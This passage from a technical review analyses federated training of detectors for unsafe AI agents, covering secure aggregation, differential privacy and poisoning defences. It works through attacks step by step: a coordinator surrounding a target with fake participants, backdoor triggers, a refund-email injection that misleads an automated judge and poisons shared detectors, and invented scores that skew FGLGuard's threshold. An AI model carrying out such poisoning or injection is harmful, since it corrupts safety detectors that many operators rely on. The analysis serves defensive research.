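This protection fails if the server colludes with enough participants. The server can tell some honest participants that C dropped out and others that C is still there, then combine the pieces it gets from both groups with those from the colluders. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) shows that this works if at least 2t − s of the s participants collude. In a cohort of 25 with t set to 17, the protocol tolerates eight dropouts, but nine colluders are enough to expose an update. Raising t to 21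 increases the number of colluders needed to 17 but reduces the number of dropouts tolerated to four.

A high t suits operators because their servers disconnect less often than phones. *FederBoost* (2020) goes further and assumes that large organisations never drop out, which makes the protocol much simpler. A single outage could then force everyone to repeat the round, but that may be acceptable in exchange for removing a mechanism that a dishonest server can abuse.

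### Surrounding one target

Whoever picks the cohort can get around secure aggregation without breaking the cryptography. Kale describes a coordinator that picks a cohort of the minimum size, in which it controls every participant except the target. If the total is 10 and the coordinator's own participants contributed 8, it can work out that the target's update is 2.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) tested the attack in simulated cohorts of 50 participants, each training on 20 examples. The server also altered the model so that updates leaked more. When all the other participants were fake, the server could separate out 87% of the target's examples according to the paper's detailed results, or 95% according to its text. With nine other honest participants the share fell to 40%, and with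 39 to zero.

The attack is plausible for phones. Google researchers once added 189 fake devices to the training of the company's keyboard app for a research project. Creating fake companies takes more effort if somebody checks who owns them, but a company that hosts an agent platform could create customer accounts at any time. The attack needs only one round, so a server that behaves properly the rest of the time may never be caught. Boenisch and colleagues point out that a few colluding employees might be enough, since two or three people can usually approve a code change.

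One defence is to stop the server from choosing the cohort. In Lotto, each participant computes a random number from its secret key and the round number, and joins if the result falls below a limit. Participants also supply a proof that others can check, so nobody can make up a number to get in. Jiang and colleagues consider a population of 200,000 with 1,000 dishonest members and cohorts of 200. A server that chose freely could always fill more than 5% of a cohort with dishonest members, but Lotto reduces the chance of this to about one in eight million. Kale suggests a similar scheme, in which the coordinator commits to a random seed in advance and derives the cohorts from it.

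A federation of 250 operators could more simply include every operator in every round. Jiang and colleagues note that selection is unnecessary when there are only tens or hundreds of participants, because all of them can take part each time. Each operator would have to train ten times as often as with cohorts of 25, but there would be no selection to manipulate.

None of this helps if most of the population is fake. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a public registry of participants' identities, so that the server cannot invent participants. For operators, the registry is useful only if someone independent of the server runs it and checks which companies have the same owner. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes using trusted hardware and having randomly chosen participants audit the server, but acknowledges that nobody can prove a cohort was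 chosen honestly once dishonest participants outnumber the cohort. In Kale's example, 26 fake operators out of 250 would be enough to rule out such a proof.

The remaining defence is for the target to add noise to its update before masking it, so that subtraction gives the attacker only a noisy version. How much this helps depends on the amount of noise.

### What differential privacy promises

Imagine training the same model twice, once with an operator's data and once without. If every possible result is about equally likely in both cases, nobody can learn much about the operator from the result. Differential privacy makes this exact. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, and for any set of results S:

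Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is 1, including the unit can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, and when ε is 3, at most 20 times. δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, such as one in a million. Leaving δ aside, an attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that an operator took part can become at most 73% sure when ε is 1, and 95% sure when ε is 3. This holds whatever else the attacker knows and however they analyze the result.

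To hide their updates, participants first clip them to a maximum length C. Without a limit, one operator could send an update so large that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The participants or the server then add Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to every number in the update. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.

With C = 1 and σ = 2, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2 for each number, which averaging over 25 operators reduces to 0.08. Because each number gets its own noise, updates with more numbers have more noise overall, while the length of the average update is still at most 1. The overall length of the noise is about 1.6 for an update of 400 numbers, about 10 for a LoRA adapter of 16,384 numbers, and about 57 for a detector with half a million weights, like FGLGuard.

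Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction each round and partly cancels out, while useful changes build up. But noise degrades small updates much less. Kale warns that full gradients may perform poorly with this much noise and gives this as one reason to prefer adapters.

### Who adds the noise

The table compares three ways to add noise for a cohort of 25 operators, with C = 1 and σ = 2. Independent noise partly cancels, so the combined noise from 25 operators is only five times as large as the noise from one.

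| Method | Noise each operator adds | Noise in the total | Whom the operators have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 2 | 10 | Nobody else |
| Central | None | 2 | Whoever sees the exact total and adds the noise |
| In shares | 0.4 | 2 | The other operators, to add their shares |

Kale's example has each operator add a share of the noise because this matches the accuracy of the central method without a trusted party. But each share is too small to protect its operator on its own. In simulated training by Jiang and colleagues, ε rose from a planned 6 to 11.8 when dishonest participants who added no noise made up 40% of the cohort.

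A target surrounded by fake operators is protected only by its own share of the noise. Kale correctly says that the attacker would still get a differentially private result rather than an exact update, but noise of 0.4 corresponds to an ε of about 14 for a single round, while the example's privacy budget for the entire training is 3. With the full local noise of 2, the same round would have an ε of about 2.3. An operator that does not trust the coordinator would therefore be safer adding all of the noise itself, even though this would make the model worse.

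### What counts as one unit

An ε means little unless someone states what it protects. Kale requires every training task to name its privacy unit, such as a record, a user or an operator.

| Privacy unit | What it protects | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One trace | Customers and operators with many traces |
| User | All of one customer's traces | Facts about the operator, such as private instructions that appear in every trace |
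| Operator | Everything one operator contributes | People whose data several operators hold |

Record-level privacy weakens quickly when one person has many records. If ε is 1 for each record, the limit for a customer with 20 records is 20, which allows a result to be almost 500 million times as likely with the customer's data as without it. Record-level privacy is therefore a poor choice for agents that serve the same customers repeatedly.

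Kale asks whether operator-level privacy might be too coarse to protect an operator's individual customers. It does protect a customer who deals with only one operator, because removing that customer's traces cannot change the result more than the guarantee allows for removing the operator's whole contribution. A customer of five operators gets a weaker guarantee, with an ε up to five times as large. The main disadvantage of operator-level privacy is that the noise has to hide a whole update instead of one trace's small part in it.

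No choice of privacy unit hides general facts. If a model learns from other operators that refund agents fall for a certain trick, it may reveal a weakness in the agents of an operator that never took part in the training.

### Privacy loss over a hundred rounds

Kale calculates the privacy loss over 100 rounds, with cohorts of 25 drawn from 250 operators. The operator is the unit of privacy, and δ is one in a million. The last two columns follow from the definition of differential privacy, ignoring δ.

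| Noise multiplier | ε after 100 rounds | A result can be at most | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 1,800 times as likely | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 81 times as likely | 98.8% |
| 2.0 | 2.9 | 18 times as likely | 94.8% |

A noise multiplier of 1.1 gives an ε of about 1.8 for one round, which is within the budget of 3, but over 100 rounds ε reaches two and a half times that budget. This happens because the noise is new each round, while an operator's data tend to push the model in the same direction every time. An operator takes part in about ten of the 100 rounds, and averaging ten noisy observations reduces the noise by a factor of about three.

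The simplest way to track the privacy loss is to add up the ε and δ of every round, as *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) does. With an ε of 1.8 per round, this would give a total of 180. The sum is a valid upper limit but far too high, because it counts the worst result in every round. Kale uses Rényi differential privacy, which accounts for how likely large and small losses are, and gets an ε of 7.5 for the same training.

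The calculation also assumes that the coordinator chooses cohorts at random, giving each operator a one-in-ten chance of taking part in a round. If the coordinator picked the same operator every time, a multiplier of 2.0 would give an ε above 35 instead of 2.9. In one case that Jiang and colleagues calculated, manipulated selection raised ε from 1.8 to 265.

If all 250 operators took part in every round, this risk would be removed. They would lose the benefit of random selection, but they could make the total noise ten times as large without making the average any noisier. The resulting ε would be slightly lower than with cohorts of 25.

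Kale points out that skewed data make it harder to stay within the budget, because the model learns more slowly and needs more rounds. Agent operators are likely to have this problem.

### How much accuracy the noise costs

LoRA adapters react badly to noise when participants train both factors at once. If the factors are B and A and the noise on them is N and M, the model gets:

(B + N)(A + M) = BA + BM + NA + NM

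The last term multiplies noise by noise, so doubling the noise makes it four times as large. Freezing A, as Sun and colleagues do, removes this term but limits what the adapter can learn. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead has each participant alternate between updating the two factors during local training. Its method, LA-LoRA, also smooths the noisy gradients by averaging neighbouring numbers. Smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it happens after the noise is added.

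They tested it with RoBERTa and 20 simulated participants on four language tasks. The table shows results for two of the tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Answers, ε = 3 | Answers, ε = 1 | Follows, ε = 3 | Follows, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors at once | 86.3% | 84.1% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| One factor frozen | 87.2% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
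| LA-LoRA | 89.8% | 88.7% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Reducing ε from 3 to 1 lowered accuracy by only about one or two percentage points, less than the gap between the best and worst methods. The choice of method mattered even more for images. On one set of small photographs with an ε of 3, training both factors at once reached 30.6% accuracy, while LA-LoRA reached 62.0%.

Privacy would reduce performance more in Kale's design than these results suggest. The privacy unit was a single record, so an ε of 3 here is a much weaker guarantee than Kale's ε of 2.9 for a whole operator. The guarantee also holds only against outsiders. By Liu and colleagues' formula, the ε with respect to the server is ten times as large in the language experiments, at 30 instead of 3. The main results also lack a version without noise, so they don't show the full loss in performance from adding privacy.

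*Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) reports improvements of up to 11.5% over other private methods on a general-knowledge test with a model of 7 billion parameters. This comparison also doesn't show how much performance is lost relative to training without privacy protection.

*DP-FedLoRA* (2025) compares training with and without noise. In one case, adding noise lowered accuracy on a test of reasoning about hypothetical situations from 40.9% to 25.0%. The ε was 25, which allows a result to be up to about 72 billion times as likely with the protected data as without it, so the model lost much of its accuracy and gained almost no formal protection. Better training methods might have reduced the drop in accuracy.

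The closest evidence for detectors of unsafe agents is Iyer's experiment on synthetic traces, where differential privacy at ε = 2.35 lowered AUROC by about 0.11. The same loss would leave FGLGuard close to guessing on Agent-SafetyBench, but the two detectors are too different for a reliable prediction.

Operator-level privacy requires the model to turn out much the same whether or not any one operator takes part. If only one operator has seen a new attack, the guarantee limits how much the others can learn about it. Clipping has the same effect, since one operator in a cohort of 25 can move the average by at most 1/25 of the maximum update length. This limit on learning about new attacks matters most to a federation, and average accuracy may also miss it. A detector with strong operator-level privacy can learn attacks that many operators have seen, but a signed list of attack indicators is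 better for the first warning.

### Attacks that survive the noise

An attack can succeed without breaking the mathematical limit if that limit is weak. Boenisch and colleagues recovered recognisable images and text even though each participant had added a share of the noise. Their altered model made the same example appear in the gradients of up to 70 different neurons, each with its own noise. Averaging 70 noisy copies reduces the noise by a factor of about eight. For text, the attacker then replaced each noisy embedding with that of the nearest token, which often removed the remaining error.

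The experiment used a noise multiplier of 0.1, shared among 100 participants, so the target added noise of only about 0.01. An operator in Kale's example would add about 40 times as much. The experiment shows that a system described as using differential privacy can still leak examples, but not that the attack would work against Kale's settings.

Examples also differed in how well the noise hid them. Clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, but an example that affects only a few neurons can change each of them strongly without exceeding the limit. An unusual attack trace might stand out in this way.

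According to Kale, other research has found that noise protects deep models less well than shallow ones at usable privacy budgets, and that attackers who account for clipping can reconstruct data even when a central party adds the noise. Kale therefore treats differential privacy as a measured reduction in the risk that someone reconstructs an update, not a guarantee against it.

Membership inference needs less information than reconstruction. Suppose a surrounded target sends an adapter update of 16,384 numbers with a total length of 1 and noise of 0.4 on each number. A typical number in the update is about 0.008, so the noise hides it. But an attacker who can predict how a certain set of traces would change the update can compare the whole update with that prediction. In that comparison, the predicted pattern would be two and a half times as strong as the noise. Noise that prevents reconstruction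 may therefore not hide whether the operator had those traces.

### When an operator leaves

A departing operator can delete its data, but its influence stays in the models it helped to train. The only complete remedy that Kale lists is to retrain from a version that predates the operator's first contribution. Retraining takes the remaining operators' computing time and weakens their privacy guarantee. With a noise multiplier of 2.0, repeating about 90 of the 100 rounds would raise their ε from 2.9 to about 4, over the budget of 3. The federation would have to add more noise, get permission for a larger budget or refuse to retrain, and it would face the same choice each time another operator left.

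Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model instead of retraining it from scratch, takes less computation, but the departing operator's remaining influence is hard to measure. Methods that need the operator's past updates are also hard to combine with secure aggregation, because the server never had access to the individual updates. Anyone who has both the original and adjusted models can compare them, which may reveal what the operator contributed.

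A federation can also argue that differential privacy has already limited the operator's influence enough to make removal unnecessary, but only if the operator was the privacy unit. Even then, the influence may be far from zero, because an ε of 2.9 allows some results to be 18 times as likely with the operator's data as without it. Kale leaves lawyers to decide whether such a limit satisfies a legal duty to delete.

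All of these methods require a record of which model versions include which operator's contributions. That record is sensitive too, since it shows who took part and when. It also doesn't help with copies outside the federation's control, because participants receive a new version of the model in every round they join, and a departing operator can't check that all of them have deleted the old ones.

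## How a federated model is poisoned

The secure aggregation and noise that make it harder to learn about an operator from its update also make a malicious update harder to notice. Poisoning means corrupting the training data or the updates so that the shared model fails, generally or in cases the attacker has chosen. An attacker can sometimes do this without taking part in the training, because an email that an honest operator's agent reads can end up in that operator's training data and affect the detector that every participant uses.

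### What an attacker might want

The attacker's simplest aim is to make the detector less accurate on everything. A competitor might want this, and it can be hard to notice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that the owner of a model with 80% accuracy may never find out that it could have reached 85%, because no reliable benchmark exists for the task. Operators of a detector like FGLGuard would have the same difficulty. FGLGuard reached an AUROC of 0.726 on Agent-SafetyBench without any attacker, and an operator who saw 0.70 instead would have little reason to suspect an attack.

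A detector with a backdoor works normally unless its input contains a trigger. The trigger can be artificial, such as a meaningless code that the attacker adds to its messages. The detector might give a risk of 0.9 to an instruction to send money to an unknown account, but 0.1 to the same instruction with the code. The trigger can also be an ordinary property of the input, such as a request about one particular bank, and the backdoor then works even on messages the attacker did not write.

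An attacker could also make the detector miss one kind of attack, no matter who carries it out. Iyer's conversational detector shows what this might look like, although the experiment did not involve poisoning. Its AUROC was 0.87 on familiar kinds of attack but 0.39 on hijacked tool calls, which were missing from its training. If hijacked calls made up 5% of unsafe cases and the detector handled the rest as well as before, its overall AUROC would fall only to 0.85. An operator who checked only the overall figure would probably miss the problem.

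Finally, an attacker may want the detector to raise false alarms about a rival's agents. It could train the detector to associate unsafe behaviour with something distinctive about the rival, such as the names of its tools or a standard phrase in its agents' replies. The detector would then block the rival's agents, and an issuer that used the detector's output as evidence would lower their trust scores.

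### Who can poison the model

| Attacker | What it controls | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious participant | Its own data, its update and the figures it reports | The server averages its update with many others |
| One party posing as many participants | The same for each fake participant | Each fake participant has to pass the identity checks |
| Someone who controls the server or the store of finished models | The shared model itself | Participants may be able to check the model against the updates |
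| An outsider | Emails, web pages, documents or tool descriptions that agents read | It doesn't control the labels or the training |

Someone who controls the server does not need to poison any updates, because they can change the model after averaging. The optional signed commitments that Kale proposes would expose a coordinator that did this, unless the attacker also controlled the aggregation service.

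Kale requires every training task to state which attackers its protections cover. A defence against one attacker may do nothing against another. For example, checking participants' identities keeps out fake companies but doesn't stop an outsider who sends emails to real ones.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the examples or their labels and lets the normal training program run. The simplest version is label flipping, which for a detector means marking safe episodes as unsafe and unsafe ones as safe. The attacker could create a blind spot by relabeling only the episodes with one kind of attack, or a backdoor by adding the trigger to unsafe episodes and labeling them safe.

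In update poisoning, the attacker writes the numbers in the update directly. This gives it more freedom than a data poisoner, who can send only updates that some set of examples could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter a value such as 50.

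Data poisoning is usually easier for an outside attacker because it doesn't require control of the training software or any knowledge of the model. Update poisoning requires an outsider to break into the software and keep control of it. But a participant that is dishonest from the start runs its own software and receives the current model in every round, so it can use either method without extra effort.

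### Large updates and small ones

Averaging weakens an attacker that controls only one participant. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and others described how an attacker can compensate by scaling up its update. Suppose ten participants count equally, and the nine honest ones propose no change to one weight because the model has almost finished training. To move the weight by 0.5, the attacker has to send 5.0, because the server divides the total by ten. If the server limits each participant's change to 1.0, the attacker can move the weight by only 0.1.

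An update of 5.0 is also easy to spot when honest updates are close to zero. The attacker can avoid notice by sending a small change in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack called Little Is Enough, in which the attacker computes honest updates from data it holds, estimates their average and spread, and sends a value slightly to one side of the average.

Suppose honest changes to a weight average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the attacker sends 0.15. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about one honest participant in six would send a value at least that high, so the attacker's value looks ordinary. With one attacker among ten participants, the average rises by only 0.005 per round. Over 100 rounds, the total shift is 0.5, about as much as the single update of 5.0 causes.

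In practice, honest participants would undo part of the change if it caused errors on their own data, so an attacker that wants general failure has to keep counteracting their updates. A backdoor is easier to maintain because honest participants have no examples with the trigger, so their training does little to remove it.

In stronger attacks, the attacker searches for the largest harmful change that will still pass the server's checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues developed one that trains the model to make more errors and then shrinks the resulting update to an acceptable length. To do this well, the attacker needs to know the checks. The task configuration in Kale's design includes the clipping rule, so a malicious participant would know exactly how long its update may be.

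A limit on each participant makes fake participants more useful to an attacker. If the attacker in the example adds five fake participants, it controls six of 15 participants. With a limit of 1.0 on each, it can move the weight by 6/15, or 0.4, instead of 0.1. Kale therefore recommends that the coordinator stop one organisation from appearing as several participants, unless the federation intends this and accounts for it. If the server weights updates by reported example counts, the attacker may not need fake participants, because it can claim more examples than it has.

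### Hostile text in an honest operator's traces

Kale warns that an attack can move from one operator's traces into a shared model. The traces may contain malicious emails, documents, search results or tool descriptions, and an operator that trains on them may pass on their effects. The draft gives no detailed example, but an attack on shops that use agents to handle refunds could work as follows:

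1. The attacker emails the refund agents of many shops. Each email asks for a refund to a new bank account and includes a false note that the shop's fraud team has approved the change.
2. Some of the agents pay. The email, the agents' messages and the payment become part of the shop's traces.
3. An automated judge reads each trace and decides whether the episode was safe. It reads the false note too, and sometimes believes it and labels the episode safe.
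4. The shop trains the detector on the labelled traces and sends its update.
5. The server includes the update in the average, and the next version of the detector gives such payments a slightly lower risk at every participant.

The shop is honest throughout. Its signature is valid, its software is unmodified and its update is within the length limit, so it would pass checks on all three.

FGLGuard copies each episode's label to every agent, so 20 mislabelled episodes in groups of four agents would become 80 mislabelled examples. The errors would also be hard to spot, because the judge agreed only moderately with GPT-5 even when nobody was trying to mislead it. Errors that an attacker causes all push the detector in the same direction, so they don't cancel out in training as random errors partly do.

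The attacker might not need to deceive the judge. It could send many harmless messages that contain an unusual reference number, and the judge would correctly label these episodes safe. If the detector learned to treat the number as a sign of safety, the attacker could later include it in a harmful message. The attacker could also try to cause false alarms against a rival by mentioning the rival's product in many obviously malicious emails, which the judge would correctly label unsafe.

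This would work only if an agent repeated the reference number or the product name, because FGLGuard uses embeddings of what the agents write, not of the emails they receive. An agent may well quote a reference number in its reply, but FGLGuard averages the embeddings of an agent's messages, so one short phrase may have too little influence.

An outsider can spread poisoned data more evenly across a federation than a malicious participant can. In a federation of 25 equally large operators, a participant that mislabels all of its data corrupts 4% of the total. An outsider that gets 4% of every operator's data mislabelled corrupts the same amount. But the outsider's attack shifts all 25 updates slightly in the same direction, so comparing them with one another would reveal little.

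The closest evidence on the size of the effect comes from *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024), which tested a federation of organisations in which 10% of every participant's data was poisoned and found a negligible loss of accuracy. However, the experiment did not involve agents' traces, and it measured overall accuracy. As the example of hijacked tool calls shows, a detector can lose most of its ability to recognise a rare attack while its overall accuracy barely changes.

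Kale recommends keeping trusted labels separate from untrusted content, recording where each training example came from, and rejecting data from unsuitable sources. A shop could label refunds by whether its accountants later found fraud, instead of asking a model that reads the attacker's text. AgentDojo's labels have a similar advantage because they come from a program. However, accountants may need weeks to find a fraud, and better labels would not stop an attacker whose messages are already labeled correctly.

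### Two weak points in FGLGuard's rules

Yu and colleagues did not test FGLGuard with malicious participants. The two attacks below come from an analysis of its published rules, not from an experiment.

The first uses domain balancing, which gave C, the lone banking operator, half of the total weight in the earlier example with two travel operators. To move a model weight by 0.5, C would have to send only 1.0, compared with 5.0 for one of ten equal participants. A limit of 1.0 would not reduce C's influence. In a larger federation, with 24 operators divided equally among three domains and one operator alone in a fourth, the lone operator would have 25% of the total weight and each of the others about 3%.

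The published procedure does not limit the length of an update. The drift penalty does not replace such a limit, because each participant applies it during its own training and a malicious participant can leave it out. Participants also report their own node counts. The smaller travel operator, which has 200 nodes to its neighbour's 600, could claim 5,400 and raise its share of the domain's weight from 25% to 90%.

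Yu and colleagues prove that a domain can't gain influence by holding more episodes or by splitting into more participants. The proof is correct, but it concerns whole domains and assumes the counts are true, so it doesn't rule out either of these attacks. A federation could limit the weight of any single operator, which would make a lone attacker less dangerous but would also take influence away from the small domains the rule is meant to help.

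The second weak point is the shared threshold, which the server sets from the risk scores and labels that participants report. On Agent-SafetyBench, the four participants had 88 safe validation episodes in total, about 22 each, and the 10% limit on false alarms allowed the threshold to block up to eight of them.

A malicious participant could change the scores of nine of its safe episodes to 0.99. Any threshold up to 0.99 would then block more than 10% of the safe episodes, so the server would have to choose a higher one. The detector would then block almost nothing at any operator. Even without an attacker, the detector trained on other domains got a threshold of 1.0 in the live AgentDojo test and never blocked anything.

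Operators would probably notice a detector that never blocked anything, so a careful attacker would change fewer scores. With five false scores, only three of the other 83 safe episodes could exceed the threshold. This would lower the effective limit on false alarms from 10% to under 4%, and the detector would miss more attacks without appearing broken.

The same method could cause false alarms if the server accepts any number of scores from a participant. An attacker could add 912 invented safe episodes with a score of 0, bringing the total to 1,000. The limit would then allow 100 false alarms, more than the number of real safe episodes. If the attacker also added one invented unsafe episode with a score of 0.01, the server would lower the threshold to 0.01 to catch it, and the detector would block nearly everything.

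Neither change to the threshold requires a malicious update, so inspecting the updates would not reveal either change. Each operator could avoid the problem by choosing a threshold from its own validation episodes, although 22 safe episodes are too few to choose one precisely.

### An experiment with poisoned language-model training

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, tested poisoning on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Ten simulated participants, three of them malicious, trained LoRA adapters. The honest participants trained on harmless and harmful requests, all with safe answers, while the malicious ones trained on harmful requests with harmful answers. Training covered four subjects in turn, including privacy and digital security, for 100 rounds each. The server picked three participants at random for each round.

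With plain averaging, only 54% of the model's answers after the fourth subject were safe according to a rule-based check, and 53% according to MD-Judge, which assesses the meaning of an answer. On the rule-based check, the share of safe answers ranged from 42% for questions about deception to 72% for questions about privacy.

The experiment had no run without attackers, so it doesn't show exactly how many of the unsafe answers the poisoning caused. But with the best defence, more than 90% of answers were safe by both measures, so the malicious updates probably caused most of the unsafe ones.

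The small cohorts may have made the attack stronger. When three of ten participants are malicious and the server picks three at random each round, at least one attacker takes part in 71% of rounds, and attackers form a majority in 18%. If all ten had taken part in every round, the attackers would always have been outnumbered seven to three. However, Ma and colleagues did not test attackers that coordinate or adapt to the defence, and such attackers might do more damage.

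The result is a good reason not to use plain averaging when several participants may be malicious. It is less informative about a federation with one malicious participant, or about a small detector that produces a risk score instead of text.

### Whether realistic attackers are too few to matter

Research on poisoning often assumes that three out of ten participants are malicious. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, earlier studies of attacks that make a model fail in general assumed that attackers controlled 20–50% of participants, which is unrealistic for systems that train on phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. Buying that many at about $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker with that much access could also make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords.

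Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data of up to 0.1% of devices, or the updates of up to 0.01%. The table shows the accuracy of three models with plain averaging at these percentages.

| Training data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Update poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
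| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The study concludes that federated learning is highly robust in practice. Its data-poisoning results support this, but losing nine or ten percentage points when one device in 10,000 is malicious is a serious failure for a system without defences. The study also left out backdoors and other targeted attacks, and it assumed that the system keeps out fake participants.

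Some later work supports the argument. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated well-known attacks under more realistic conditions on images, text and tables. The results became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several attacks stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. One reason is that the server rarely picks the same device in consecutive rounds. If it chooses 10% of devices for each round, a given device has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five times in a row. *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) found that attacks raised error rates less among many devices than among a few organisations, because malicious devices might not take part in every round.

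Poisoning has done serious damage in simulations where attackers control a larger share of devices. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 devices, with 1% of them taking part in each round. Against SignGuard, a defence designed to resist malicious updates, the paper's measure of damage was 22 when attackers controlled 5% of devices and 73 when they controlled 20%, which left the model almost unusable. This doesn't contradict Shejwalkar and colleagues, because even 5% of devices is 50 times the largest share they consider realistic.

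For organisations, however, 5% is a small share. A single malicious operator makes up 4% of a federation of 25, which is 40 times the realistic limit for data poisoning on phones and 400 times the limit for update poisoning. Even among 100 operators, an attacker controls at least 1%. A small federation may also choose to include every operator in every round to protect its members from a dishonest coordinator. A malicious operator then has a chance to influence the model each time.

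Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore make a separate argument for federations of up to 100 organisations, where they found data poisoning completely ineffective even with plain averaging. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* reports a similar result for a federation of 20, where poisoning one participant's data had a negligible effect on accuracy. Poisoning 40% of participants also did little harm if only a quarter of each one's examples were bad. The argument seems to hold for tens of operators when an attack uses bad data to make the model fail generally.

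The case against update poisoning among organisations is weaker because it rests on contracts and professional maintenance rather than an experiment. A contract gives a known company a strong reason not to cheat, since the others could identify it and sue, but it doesn't stop someone who breaks into that company's training system. Professional maintenance makes a break-in harder but, as the Hugging Face breach showed, not impossible. An attacker needs to break into only one of 25 operators, so the federation's security depends on its least secure member.

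One of the reassuring arguments, from Chen and colleagues, is that attackers who scale up their updates rely on secure aggregation to hide them, and more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not use it. This argument is weaker for a federation that followed Kale's recommendations, because it would use secure aggregation and the server could not see an individual update of 5.0. Most of the platforms would not block such an update either, since only two of the nine industrial platforms in the comparison offer a rule for combining updates that is designed to resist malicious ones.

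The argument about what share of participants an attacker can realistically control relies on the difficulty of taking over each one. It applies least to an outsider who writes text for agents to read, because this attacker doesn't have to take over any participants. Sending the same email to all 25 operators takes hardly more effort than sending it to one.

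## How poisoned updates are caught or limited

If nothing limits the size of an update, one malicious participant can move an averaged model as far as it likes. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof that the same is true of any rule that sums updates using fixed weights. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits extreme updates. Such rules stop crude attacks, but they can discard the first evidence of a new attack, and an attacker who knows the rule can often stay within its limits.

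### Five rules for combining updates

Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 10 to one weight, and the participant that sent 10 is malicious. The mean is 2.8, nearly three times the honest participants' average of 1.0.

Norm clipping with a maximum length of 1.5 shrinks the update of 10 to 1.5, which lowers the mean to 1.1. Clipping works if honest updates rarely exceed the limit and if attackers are few, because each attacker can still send an update as long as the limit in any direction.

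*EIFL* (2026) describes the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle of the participants' values for each weight separately, which is 1.0 in this example. This works only if more than half of the participants are honest and their values lie close together.

The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. *PRoVeFL* (2026) writes it for n participants as:

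trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2f)

With f = 1, the server drops the lowest value, 0.9, and the highest, 10, and averages the remaining three to get 1.03. The server has to choose an f at least as large as the number of attackers. If two participants had sent 10 and the others 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, dropping one value at each end would leave one 10 and give an average of 4.0.

Krum compares whole updates. With n participants and f attackers, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and the server uses only the update with the lowest score. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates; *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the formula. In the example, each score uses two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the update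 of 10 scores about 160, so Krum picks 1.0. Krum needs a tight group of honest updates and a large enough cohort. With three participants and one attacker, n − f − 2 is zero, so Krum has no neighbours to compare.

FLTrust, a method from 2021, compares updates with a reference. In each round, the server trains the model on a small, clean dataset of its own to get a reference update g₀. Participant k's update gₖ then gets the weight:

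max(0, cos(gₖ, g₀))

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server also rescales every update to the length of g₀ before averaging. If g₀ is (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and gets a weight of 0.6, while an update of (−10, 0) gets a weight of 0.

FLTrust depends on the server's data resembling the participants' data. A federation of agent operators could use a public benchmark for this data, but a reference update from the wrong benchmark might point in the wrong direction. G-Safeguard, when trained on other data, was close to guessing on Agent-SafetyBench. All of these rules except clipping also need a server that sees the individual updates and applies the rule honestly.

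### An attacker or a new attack

Now suppose the five changes are 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 2.

| Rule | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 10 | 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.34 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.07 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0 or 0.1 (a tie) |

The operator that sent 2 may be an attacker, or it may be the one honest operator that has met a new attack, in which case its update is the most useful of the five. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum discard the update either way, because the numbers are the same. Clipping keeps most of the update's effect, but it would do the same for an attacker's update.

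The server needs other evidence to tell the two apart. It could set the unusual update aside and ask the operator to describe the attack. It could then build test cases from the description and check whether a model that includes the update handles them better. This takes time, but an operator with a real discovery has good reason to cooperate.

Skewed data can make a robust rule such as the median fail even when every operator is honest. Suppose three operators have each seen a different attack, and their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which teaches the shared model a little about each attack, but the median of each coordinate is 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

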